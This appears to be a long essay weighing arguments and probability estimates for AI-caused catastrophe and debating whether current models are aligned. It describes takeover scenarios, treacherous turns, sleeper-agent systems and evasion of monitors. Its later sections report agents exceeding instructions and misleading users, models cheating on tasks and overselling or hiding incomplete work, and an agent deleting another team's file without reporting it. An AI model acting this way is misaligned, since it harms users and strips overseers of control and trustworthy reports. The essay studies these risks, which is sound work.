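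He accepts that the willingness might be hard to create. An AI that pursues a long-term goal creatively has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever the goal. If its training rules out one way of resisting, it may look for another that the training missed. It might also deceive its testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. These are serious problems, but they require separate evidence, because the book's case that AI minds will be alien doesn't establish that they will be fatal.

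Soares and Yudkowsky also argue that an AI would have many drives, and that if even one could never be satisfied, it would have a reason to take over. Carlsmith replies that a weak reason might not be enough if taking over was difficult or likely to fail. MacAskill suggests that a misaligned AI that disliked risk might prefer to make a deal with people. Bensinger answers that seizing control is sometimes the safer choice, because the people it left in charge could build a rival. An AI that could take over easily would have little reason to bargain, so this disagreement depends partly on how powerful the AI would be.

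### Whether a superintelligence would win

Soares and Yudkowsky compare humanity in such a conflict to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern military. The switches in computer chips work far faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and discover technologies that nobody had anticipated. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability.

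Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a superhuman AI that secretly copies itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only later. Kraus objects that people could stop a real AI at the obstacles Sable overcomes. Companies could protect their models from theft, laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI systems could monitor the more powerful ones for signs of malice.

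Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. At least one real company has been more careful than Sable's makers. Anthropic was already assessing the risk of sabotage by its own models in 2025, though such assessments can be wrong.

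Bentham's Bulldog gives a 20 percent chance that advanced AI could not defeat humanity. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps the cleverest person ever and still could not have taken over the world. But one man is a poor comparison for a machine that could run thousands of copies of itself at high speed. Kraus's doubt about how fast an AI could develop new weapons is harder to answer. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence to learn a great deal from existing data and simulations, and so need few experiments. That could make research much faster, but inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still take a long time.

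A misaligned superintelligence might also have to defeat other AI systems. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of capable ones by then, and that some might help stop it. The authors reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those systems on our side either, and that the systems might cooperate with one another against us. This reply works only if alignment has failed almost everywhere, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects the earlier steps of the argument.

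The claim that AI would win is most convincing for a machine smarter than all of humanity together. It's much less convincing for one only somewhat better than the best humans, as Sable is when it starts its takeover.

### Whether people get only one try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Soares and Yudkowsky think this won't work for superintelligence because of what they call the gap between before and after. Developers can safely test their methods while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, a failure of those methods could be fatal. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and often cannot repair after launch. They also cite nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run out of control faster than operators can respond, and computer security, where intelligent attackers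 search for any flaw.

MacAskill objects that people could cross the gap gradually, using today's AI to help align a slightly better system, then using both to align the next. Kraus adds that the authors never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone.

Bensinger answered MacAskill with a story about a general whose army grows by one soldier a day. The growth is gradual, but there is still a first day on which he could stage a successful coup, and his good behaviour before then is not reliable evidence of what he will do then. Bensinger also said that MIRI considers present alignment research insufficient rather than irrelevant.

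The story shows that gradual progress doesn't remove the dangerous moment. But the general's employers might learn a lot in the meantime, especially if they could partly read his mind. Bensinger would reply that they could train him to stop thinking about a coup while he was weak and still not know whether the change would last once he was strong.

Carlsmith agrees that there will probably be a first time when an AI could kill us and must not. He wants developers to make that moment as similar as possible to what they have already tested, and to finish testing a system at one level of ability before giving it more access to the world. He compares this to getting to know someone well before giving them a dangerous responsibility, and not giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day. He concedes that this would be much harder if an AI were improving itself very quickly, but an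 AI's abilities and its access don't always have to increase at the same time.

AI might also do much of the alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a system clever enough to find good solutions by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim that people can't tell which solutions are right. Kraus considers that claim rather bold and finds it hard to rule out a future AI that is useful for this work without being murderous. Even limited help could make success more likely, though nobody has shown that it would be enough.

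The dispute also concerns whether there will be a clear warning. Bentham's Bulldog expects a misaligned AI to try something terrible and fail before any AI could succeed. If alignment has failed, he gives a 60 percent chance that people will notice the danger and shut the technology down until they have solved the problem. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that there may be no unmistakable alarm while AI is still weak. Each escape attempt might be only a little more competent than the last, and people would get used to them. This is a good reason not to wait for a disaster before acting, but near-certainty of extinction requires a useful warning to be very unlikely, and Soares and Yudkowsky haven't shown that.

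### How confident the argument allows anyone to be

Even if every step is probable, the conclusion may be much less so. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent.

Harms lists the probabilities that Bentham's Bulldog gives to five things that could prevent catastrophe. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the list having failed.

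| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find other alignment methods that work | 70% | 30% |
| People see the danger and shut it down in time | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives about 2.6 percent, his estimate of the risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He considers this alarming, and he adds about 8 percent for other ways people could use AI to cause a similar catastrophe.

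Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't adjust their later estimates enough after supposing that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they choose moderate probabilities for every stage. With enough stages, they can make almost anything look unlikely. Harms shows that the same method can also make extinction look likely. If someone guesses that humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the total chance of extinction is 63 percent.

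The stages are not independent, but their probabilities can still be multiplied if each one assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Bentham's Bulldog replies that his estimates already do this, though he may not have adjusted them enough. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case any method fails 90 percent of the time, or easy, in which case any method fails 10 percent of the time. A first method then has a 50 percent chance of failing. If it fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that a second method also fails rises to 82 percent.

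Bentham's Bulldog gives better alignment methods a 70 percent chance of success, the same as ordinary training, even after supposing that ordinary training has failed. This looks too optimistic. But if we raise his 30 percent chance that the better methods fail to 82 percent and leave everything else alone, his overall risk estimate rises only to about 7 percent. The objection that the two failures are linked can make his estimate look too low without bringing it near certainty.

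The argument from multiple routes is also partly right. If a superintelligence had three independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 70 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97 percent of the time. This supports the claim that it would win, but doesn't make its goals any more likely to be bad. Harms also mentions people using an aligned AI to do something horrific, a single rogue system with an unstoppable weapon, and a gradual loss of human power. These possibilities are good reasons to think the total risk from AI is higher than 2.6 percent. But each needs its own argument, and a gradual loss of power might not kill anyone.

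Bensinger used a similar argument against MacAskill. He thought MacAskill's hopes depended on several debatable premises, such as slow and predictable progress, and that it was hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all of them together. That would leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill, who puts the risk of AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent, replied that the book he was criticising argues for something much stronger. His reply holds, because showing that optimists can't be sure of survival does not show that extinction is almost certain.

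Harms also argues that critics have misunderstood Soares and Yudkowsky's thesis, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods. He distinguishes this from the claim that readers should believe it with more than 90 percent confidence. He thinks a non-expert reader shouldn't become extremely confident after one short book, and that Soares and Yudkowsky's own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without success. *The title is reasonable* is a similar defence by a writer who thinks the book's title is probably true, but is less sure than they are.

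Harms is right that weak evidence doesn't refute the thesis, and the authors may have good private reasons for their confidence. But readers can't examine years of failed attempts that the book doesn't present, and they still need to decide how far to believe its title. A critic can reasonably say that the published argument supports "this could easily happen" much better than "this will happen". Buck Shlegeris, who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, made roughly this complaint. He thought weaker claims would be enough for most decisions people face, and that the authors had chosen to emphasise a stronger one without justifying it.

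## The argument for a serious but minority chance

Many people who take AI catastrophe seriously consider it much less likely than Soares and Yudkowsky do, who are nearly certain of it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has helped award AI safety grants, describes this group in his *Book Review* (2025) of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that most people in the field, himself included, are "uncertain and confused and looking for least-bad incremental solutions". He says they expect AI to be an exciting technology, but see perhaps a 5, 15 or 30 percent chance that it will turn against humanity in a catastrophic way. Alexander calls himself "a boring moderate" and puts his own p(doom) below 25 percent.

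MacAskill described a similar position in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the risk of AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", gave 1 to 40 percent as an example, and said he thought Christiano and Shlegeris shared this broad picture. His own estimate is between 1 and 10 percent. He wants people to try many technical and political measures at once, because each could reduce the risk a little.

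Alexander and MacAskill describe colleagues they know, which is weaker evidence than a survey. The moderates still take the danger seriously. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, reports that advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether people would die out. Moderates often reach their lower figures by breaking the path to catastrophe into parts and estimating how likely each one is.

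### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His breakdown of that risk is one of the most detailed.

He had in mind a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, though it doesn't have to be a superintelligence. It makes plans using a model of the world accurate enough for it to understand what it would gain from having power over people.

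| Premise | Chance, if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
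| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith differs most from Soares and Yudkowsky on the third premise. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that won't do so in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and its access to the world. He thought training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. A system could get through such training by pretending, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it, and he expected people to be looking for this.

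His 40 percent estimate also reflects the worry that companies might overestimate how well they could control a very profitable system, or might knowingly take the risk because their rivals were taking it.

On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give people some warning. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He still thought damage on that scale was more likely than not, given the earlier premises, because many organisations would be using these systems and some would be careless. He gave the fifth premise only 40 percent because he saw a very big difference between that much damage and the loss of all human power.

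Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent is imprecise. When he used the lowest and highest values he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried an argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this was a limited check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

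By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate above 10 percent. He gave no new figures for the separate premises when he announced the change, but the old ones show how easily the estimate could rise. After the past five years of progress, 65 percent by 2070 looks low for the first premise. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or nearly 10 percent, which is almost double the original estimate without any new pessimism about alignment.

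Carlsmith has become more worried about alignment as well. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He thought no company, including Anthropic, his new employer, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and this had made him more pessimistic. He summarised the plan as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, so the phrase alone doesn't show that he still thinks catastrophe is less likely than not.

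### Christiano's several answers

Carlsmith estimated the risk from one kind of disaster. In 2023 Christiano published estimates for several kinds, because people often misunderstood his answer when they asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome.

He gave AI takeover a 22 percent chance, with 15 percent for takeover by systems that people had built and 7 percent for a later takeover by systems that those AIs had built. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years.

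These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The 46 percent consists of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, and 15 percent for other ways of ruining the future.

Christiano's "p(doom)" in 2023 therefore depended on what "doom" meant. It was 20 percent if doom meant the death of most people and 22 percent if it meant an AI takeover. If it meant extinction or a permanent loss of human power, but not other kinds of ruined future, it was roughly 22 + 9, or 31 percent. If it meant any irreversible disaster, it was 46 percent. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander listed a single range for Christiano, 10 to 20 percent.

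The breakdown also shows why takeover and death need separate estimates. Christiano thought most people would survive in about half of the takeovers he imagined, mainly because AI systems might care about humans at least a little. Soares thinks nobody knows how to give an AI even that much concern for us. By "most humans die" Christiano meant more than half the population, so his figure for extinction would have been lower.

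All these estimates assumed that people would try to prevent disaster. When a reader asked about a world with no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50 percent, up from his original 15. If that neglect continued indefinitely, he said, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80 or 90 percent. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since companies would take some precautions just to make a working product. He also said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be.

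He warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33 percent one day and 66 the next. That imprecision is a good reason to ignore the difference between his 20 and 22 percent estimates, but it matters less for the difference between 20 and 46 percent, which comes mostly from counting different outcomes.

Christiano's 2026 estimates cover only the next one to three years, whereas his 2023 estimate of 22 percent had no time limit. His 15 percent estimate for three years could be consistent with a 22 percent total only if most of the risk fell within those three years.

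### Four ways humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could escape destruction and what each escape would require. They discuss four possibilities and compare them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

One possibility is a technical plateau, in which the science proves too difficult and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us. To protect humanity, the plateau would have to come well before superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might also be dangerous if they controlled much of the world's economy and weapons.

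Humanity could also ban the research, an outcome Cappelen and colleagues call a cultural plateau. Governments would have to agree that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then cooperate even though each could gain by continuing alone. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade governments if AI had clearly caused it and developers couldn't easily correct the fault. Safety researchers who prevent a medium-sized accident may therefore also prevent the ban it would have led to, leaving people exposed to a worse accident. Cappelen and colleagues want campaigners to be ready to use accidents, though they don't conclude that anyone should let them happen.

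The third possibility is that AI systems are weakly aligned, meaning that they have no reason to destroy us, even if they aren't good. An AI interested only in pure mathematics or in exploring space might leave people alone. But it would need energy and materials, and it might resist human control. Companies would also have little use for an AI that left for space, so they would build another.

If alignment fails, people could still survive through oversight, by reliably detecting and disabling any AI system with the goal of destroying them. But oversight would have to keep working. Even if the risk of a fatal failure were only 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 2,000 years would be about 86 percent.

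A period of that length matters because Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over a few thousand years. Besides extinction, they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems govern and people still run their own lives. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which run only to 2070 and include any permanent loss of human power.

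The authors calculate the risk implied by several imaginary people's estimates. Each percentage below is the chance that one possibility saves humanity if the possibilities to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
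| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Because the method multiplies the chances of failure, modest disagreements about each possibility lead to large differences in the final estimate. The strong optimist gives each possibility nine times the chance that the pessimist does, but the pessimist's estimate of the overall risk is 6,561 times the optimist's.

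Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that a technical plateau or a ban will save us must also be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither did, or the total risk will not fall below 5 percent. They think this is a lot of confidence to place in methods with such serious problems.

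The arithmetic is right, but not everyone will find 75 percent excessive. Bentham's Bulldog's estimates from the previous section imply a 91 percent chance that either ordinary training or some other alignment method will be good enough. The calculation also assumes these are the only ways to survive. The authors acknowledge there may be others, and a fifth way with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column.

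### The same 20 percent from different beliefs

Two people can also agree on the total while disagreeing about almost everything that goes into it. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show this with four probabilities:

- p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p2 is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions.
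- p3 is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the beginning.
- p4 is the chance that, if its goals start out good, it can't correct them when they later turn out to be flawed.

They define doom as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and in their model there are two ways to reach it. Either a misaligned AI takes over, or a well-meaning one takes over and later goes wrong:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

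Here are three of their examples, with the chance of any AI takeover (p1 × p2) added.

| Beliefs | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Any takeover | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 19% |
| The AI will arrive, but people will probably stay in control | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The AI will arrive and probably take over, but its goals will very likely be good | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 15% |

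Growiec and Prettner call these inputs "rough numerical guesses". They matched the totals to p(doom) estimates published by well-known people, but warn readers not to attribute the separate inputs to those people.

The three totals are close, but the three people expect very different futures. The first thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI won't arrive. The third thinks AI will probably end up running the world and that this will probably be wonderful. Many advocates would call a permanent AI takeover a catastrophe even if the AI meant well, and by their definition the third person's p(doom) is 80 percent.

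New evidence could also make the three people's estimates diverge. If they all learned that transformative AI would certainly take over once it existed, their estimates would become about 38, 65 and 19 percent. The second person would be alarmed, having relied heavily on people staying in control, while the third person's estimate would barely change. People who share an estimate of about 20 percent may therefore worry about different news and want to fund different safeguards.

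### What the moderates disagree about

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander put the chance that AI kills us at about 33 percent. He reached this estimate largely by asking which of two kinds of AI would come first, rather than by multiplying the probabilities of a list of premises. The first kind could invent weapons capable of killing everyone, while working in secret against people trying to stop it. The second could work out how to prevent this, with all the computing power, data and human help it needed. The second task seemed easier to him, so he expected AI capable of it to arrive first.

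Alexander's main doubt was that the helpful systems might be sleeper agents with hidden goals. Such a system could offer a convincing but wrong solution to alignment, and the next generation would inherit the fault. He therefore thought a lot depended on whether people could check a solution they couldn't have found themselves. High-school students can use calculus and confirm that it works, though it took Newton to invent it. But a pessimistic friend pointed out that far fewer people could notice if calculus failed in some unusual case.

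Another source of disagreement is how quickly AI will improve, and so how long people will have to learn from each generation. MacAskill expects that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year, while some of his colleagues expect ten years' worth or more. He thinks this difference could explain much of why he is more optimistic than they are, though he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of the larger acceleration.

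Both cruxes concern things nobody has yet observed, so moderates can hold quite different estimates without any of them making an obvious mistake. Some have also changed their estimates. Alexander's fell from about 33 percent in 2023 to below 25 percent in 2025, while Carlsmith's rose.

### Too low, or only guesswork?

Some advocates think this style of reasoning makes the danger look smaller than it is. When Carlsmith posted his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for comment, one reader pointed out that a 5 percent risk means being about 95 percent confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. He thought this was far too confident for such an uncertain question. He also suspected Carlsmith of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

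The same reader complained that people worried about AI habitually published their lowest defensible figures. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1 and 10 percent, although the reader believed most specialists would have said more than 10. "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism," he wrote. Carlsmith replied that people could also exaggerate the risk to be cautious, and that he had tried to do neither.

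Part of this criticism is clearly right, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises were false, for instance if somebody released a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his total a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two. In his reply to the reader, he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his estimate to about 10 percent, still far from near-certainty.

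A forecaster who joined the discussion defended the method. He argued that people often overestimate the chance that a warning sign will lead to something dramatic, such as an argument between countries leading to war, and that thinking through each step in between helps correct this. He added that the opposite method can mislead too, because a long list of fairly plausible routes to disaster can make disaster seem almost inevitable.

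Another reader of the *Draft report* thought Carlsmith's method would obscure the truth, because there are many ways to fool yourself with figures. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to give people something specific to disagree with, and he expected most of them to dispute particular premises instead of the method. The breakdown does make that easier, since someone who rejects his 5 percent can say, for example, that alignment is harder than he thinks or that people are less likely to react in time. But his estimate is the product of six guesses, and multiplying them doesn't make it any more reliable than they are.

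Carlsmith gave two more reasons to doubt himself. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it, which could have distorted his judgement in ways that were hard to correct. The second reason also applies to many other advocates.

Alexander argues that even someone who thinks the full nightmare scenario depends on a long chain of assumptions will find it hard to put its chance in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. This is too strong, since Carlsmith's low-end inputs gave about 0.1 percent over nearly fifty years.

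Alexander is more persuasive when he explains why people ignore such estimates. We constantly hear warnings of disasters that would change everything if true, from collapsing sperm counts to dying insects, and we can't investigate them all, so we wait for firmer evidence. He admits that this habit has often served people well. Governments that acted on fears of overpopulation forcibly sterilised millions of people to prevent a catastrophe that never came. But the same habit left countries unprepared for COVID-19 while the virus was still mostly in China. He has no simple rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and thinks it takes practical wisdom. He thinks AI deserves more concern than most speculative dangers, partly because people may not be able to correct a mistake once a superintelligence exists.

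## How advocates judge the models now in use

Very few advocates expect the models people use today to cause a catastrophe. Soares and Yudkowsky say ChatGPT won't kill everyone, and Hubinger calls the risk from existing models low. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post he adapted in November 2025 from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said it would be a close call to choose between what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and a typical person would each want after ideal reflection, but he would probably pick Claude.

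METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives a reason that doesn't depend on the models' good character. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) exceeded their instructions or misled people. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. A few cases were nearly serious enough to set up a minimal rogue deployment, in which an AI runs outside its developer's control. But METR thought that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down was "well beyond the agents' observed capabilities". No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if it was in place.

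Evidence that today's models are safe is less comforting if much stronger models are only months away. Christiano estimates about a 10 percent risk of takeover in the coming year, mostly from systems that don't exist yet. Advocates therefore argue less about whether today's models are safe than about what their behaviour implies for the next ones.

### The case that alignment is already working

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in November 2025 that present methods will probably be enough to align AI. He described himself as "fairly convinced" in the post, titled *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* The next month he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

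The traditional fear was that hard training on an imperfect measure of success would give an AI goals that people don't share. Garriga-Alonso says that companies are training models ever harder, yet the models are getting better at doing what their developers intend. He compares them to "the world's smartest 12-year-old", very nice and somewhat naive.

Garriga-Alonso also reinterprets some of the alarming experiments. In one, the testing group Apollo Research had a ChatGPT-powered agent trade shares under pressure from its managers, then gave it inside information about a merger, and it made the illegal trade. He thinks the agent had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted it to. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0 percent when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, Cundy and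 Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the detector kept working even though the researchers never updated it.

Garriga-Alonso responds to the objection that current models behave well because they are too weak to take over. He argues that they are also too weak to hide their plans. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and he says nobody has found them plotting a takeover there. He sees no reason for such thoughts to appear suddenly in a later model, especially if developers use each well-behaved model to help supervise the next.

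David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more hopeful. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, after finding current models more aligned than he had expected. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

Later findings contradict some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence. He wrote that a model that cheats will admit it when asked and agree that it was wrong. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models often failed to admit cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Clear instructions don't always prevent cheating, either. One reader of his post pointed to Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible tasks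 35 percent of the time even when the instructions asked it to report the problem instead.

### Why Hubinger expects harder problems

Hubinger accepts most of this picture of current models but draws a different conclusion. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, which compares the difficulty of alignment to building a steam engine, flying to the moon or solving the P versus NP problem in computer science. If developers only have to train away faults they can see, alignment is at the steam-engine level, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks the moon-landing level is still very possible, because most of the evidence so far would look the same if alignment were that hard.

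One hard problem is supervising a system cleverer than its supervisors. Today people can read a record of what a model did, decide whether it was acceptable and correct the training. They can't do this reliably when the work is too complex for them to understand. Hubinger says developers haven't really faced this problem yet, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer that they are still working "on easy mode".

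Another task is making sure a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply when nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger listed three ways this could go catastrophically wrong, and he reviewed them in his post.

| What could produce a misaligned AI | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% | Now 1–5%; larger models have remained predictors |
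| Later training that selects a bad character from the many a model can imitate | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely tested |

The bad characters that have appeared so far resemble AIs from fiction. They do melodramatic things like blackmail and write their motives into their reasoning. Hubinger expects more capable models to be able to play subtler characters that hide better.

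He worries most about the commercial temptation to train an AI that could run a company for years. Such an AI would be extremely valuable, but its training would reward it for gathering money and influence and for staying in operation. Enough of this training might create an agent with a lasting goal of its own, instead of a character borrowed from human writing. The agent would then have a reason to behave well until training was over, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and because its results would be good, training would not correct its goal.

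Garriga-Alonso disputed the last steps when the two debated the post. He thought a model trained to accept correction would accept it, because language models reason more like the people they learned from than like single-minded maximisers. He also argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to seize control. Hubinger answered that if people used a misaligned model to help build its successor, it could pass on its own goals and leave the takeover to a more capable system.

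Hubinger lowered his first estimate when larger text predictors turned out not to have goals of their own, so it isn't quite fair to say that no good behaviour would ever count against his position. His third concern can also be tested in advance. He wants researchers to train small models on long tasks in controlled conditions and see what kind of agent results.

### Whether current models really behave well

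Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks even Hubinger's praise for current models is too generous. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he complains that the models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He adds that they quite often cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear. His evidence comes mostly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

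Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its write-up. When he asks a model directly whether it has followed all the instructions, it typically admits at once that it hasn't. He is glad that it doesn't lie outright, but the admission suggests that it could have told him earlier. Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helps only partly. Some reviewers have wrongly concluded from a write-up that a task was complete, even though Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

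Greenblatt acknowledges that he sees more of this than most users because he gives models huge tasks at the edge of their ability, leaves them to work alone for long periods, and often chooses work that is hard to check. A programmer who follows each step of an ordinary coding job would see less. In some of his examples, it is also hard to tell whether the model was careless or not capable enough.

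He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it is a mix of habits that scored well in training because graders couldn't always tell thorough work from work that only looked thorough. He doesn't think the models are pursuing a secret plan. He gave a 70 percent chance that the exact problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear.

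But he thought it very likely that similar problems would remain on tasks where even human experts disagree. Like Cotra, he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix faults that customers can't easily see, such as a weak argument in a long research paper. Greenblatt expects people to hand over most AI safety research to AI systems eventually, and much of that research is just as hard to check. A model that was better at seeming right than at being right could convince everyone that it had solved alignment when it hadn't.

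Hubinger and Greenblatt both worry about future models but disagree about how well current ones behave. Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" should mean. Hubinger considers cheating a visible fault that developers can probably train away, while Greenblatt thinks a model that cheats isn't really trying to do what he asked.

### How often models cheat

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, because the AI gets the reward for a task without doing it as intended. Rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios.

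In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

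| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

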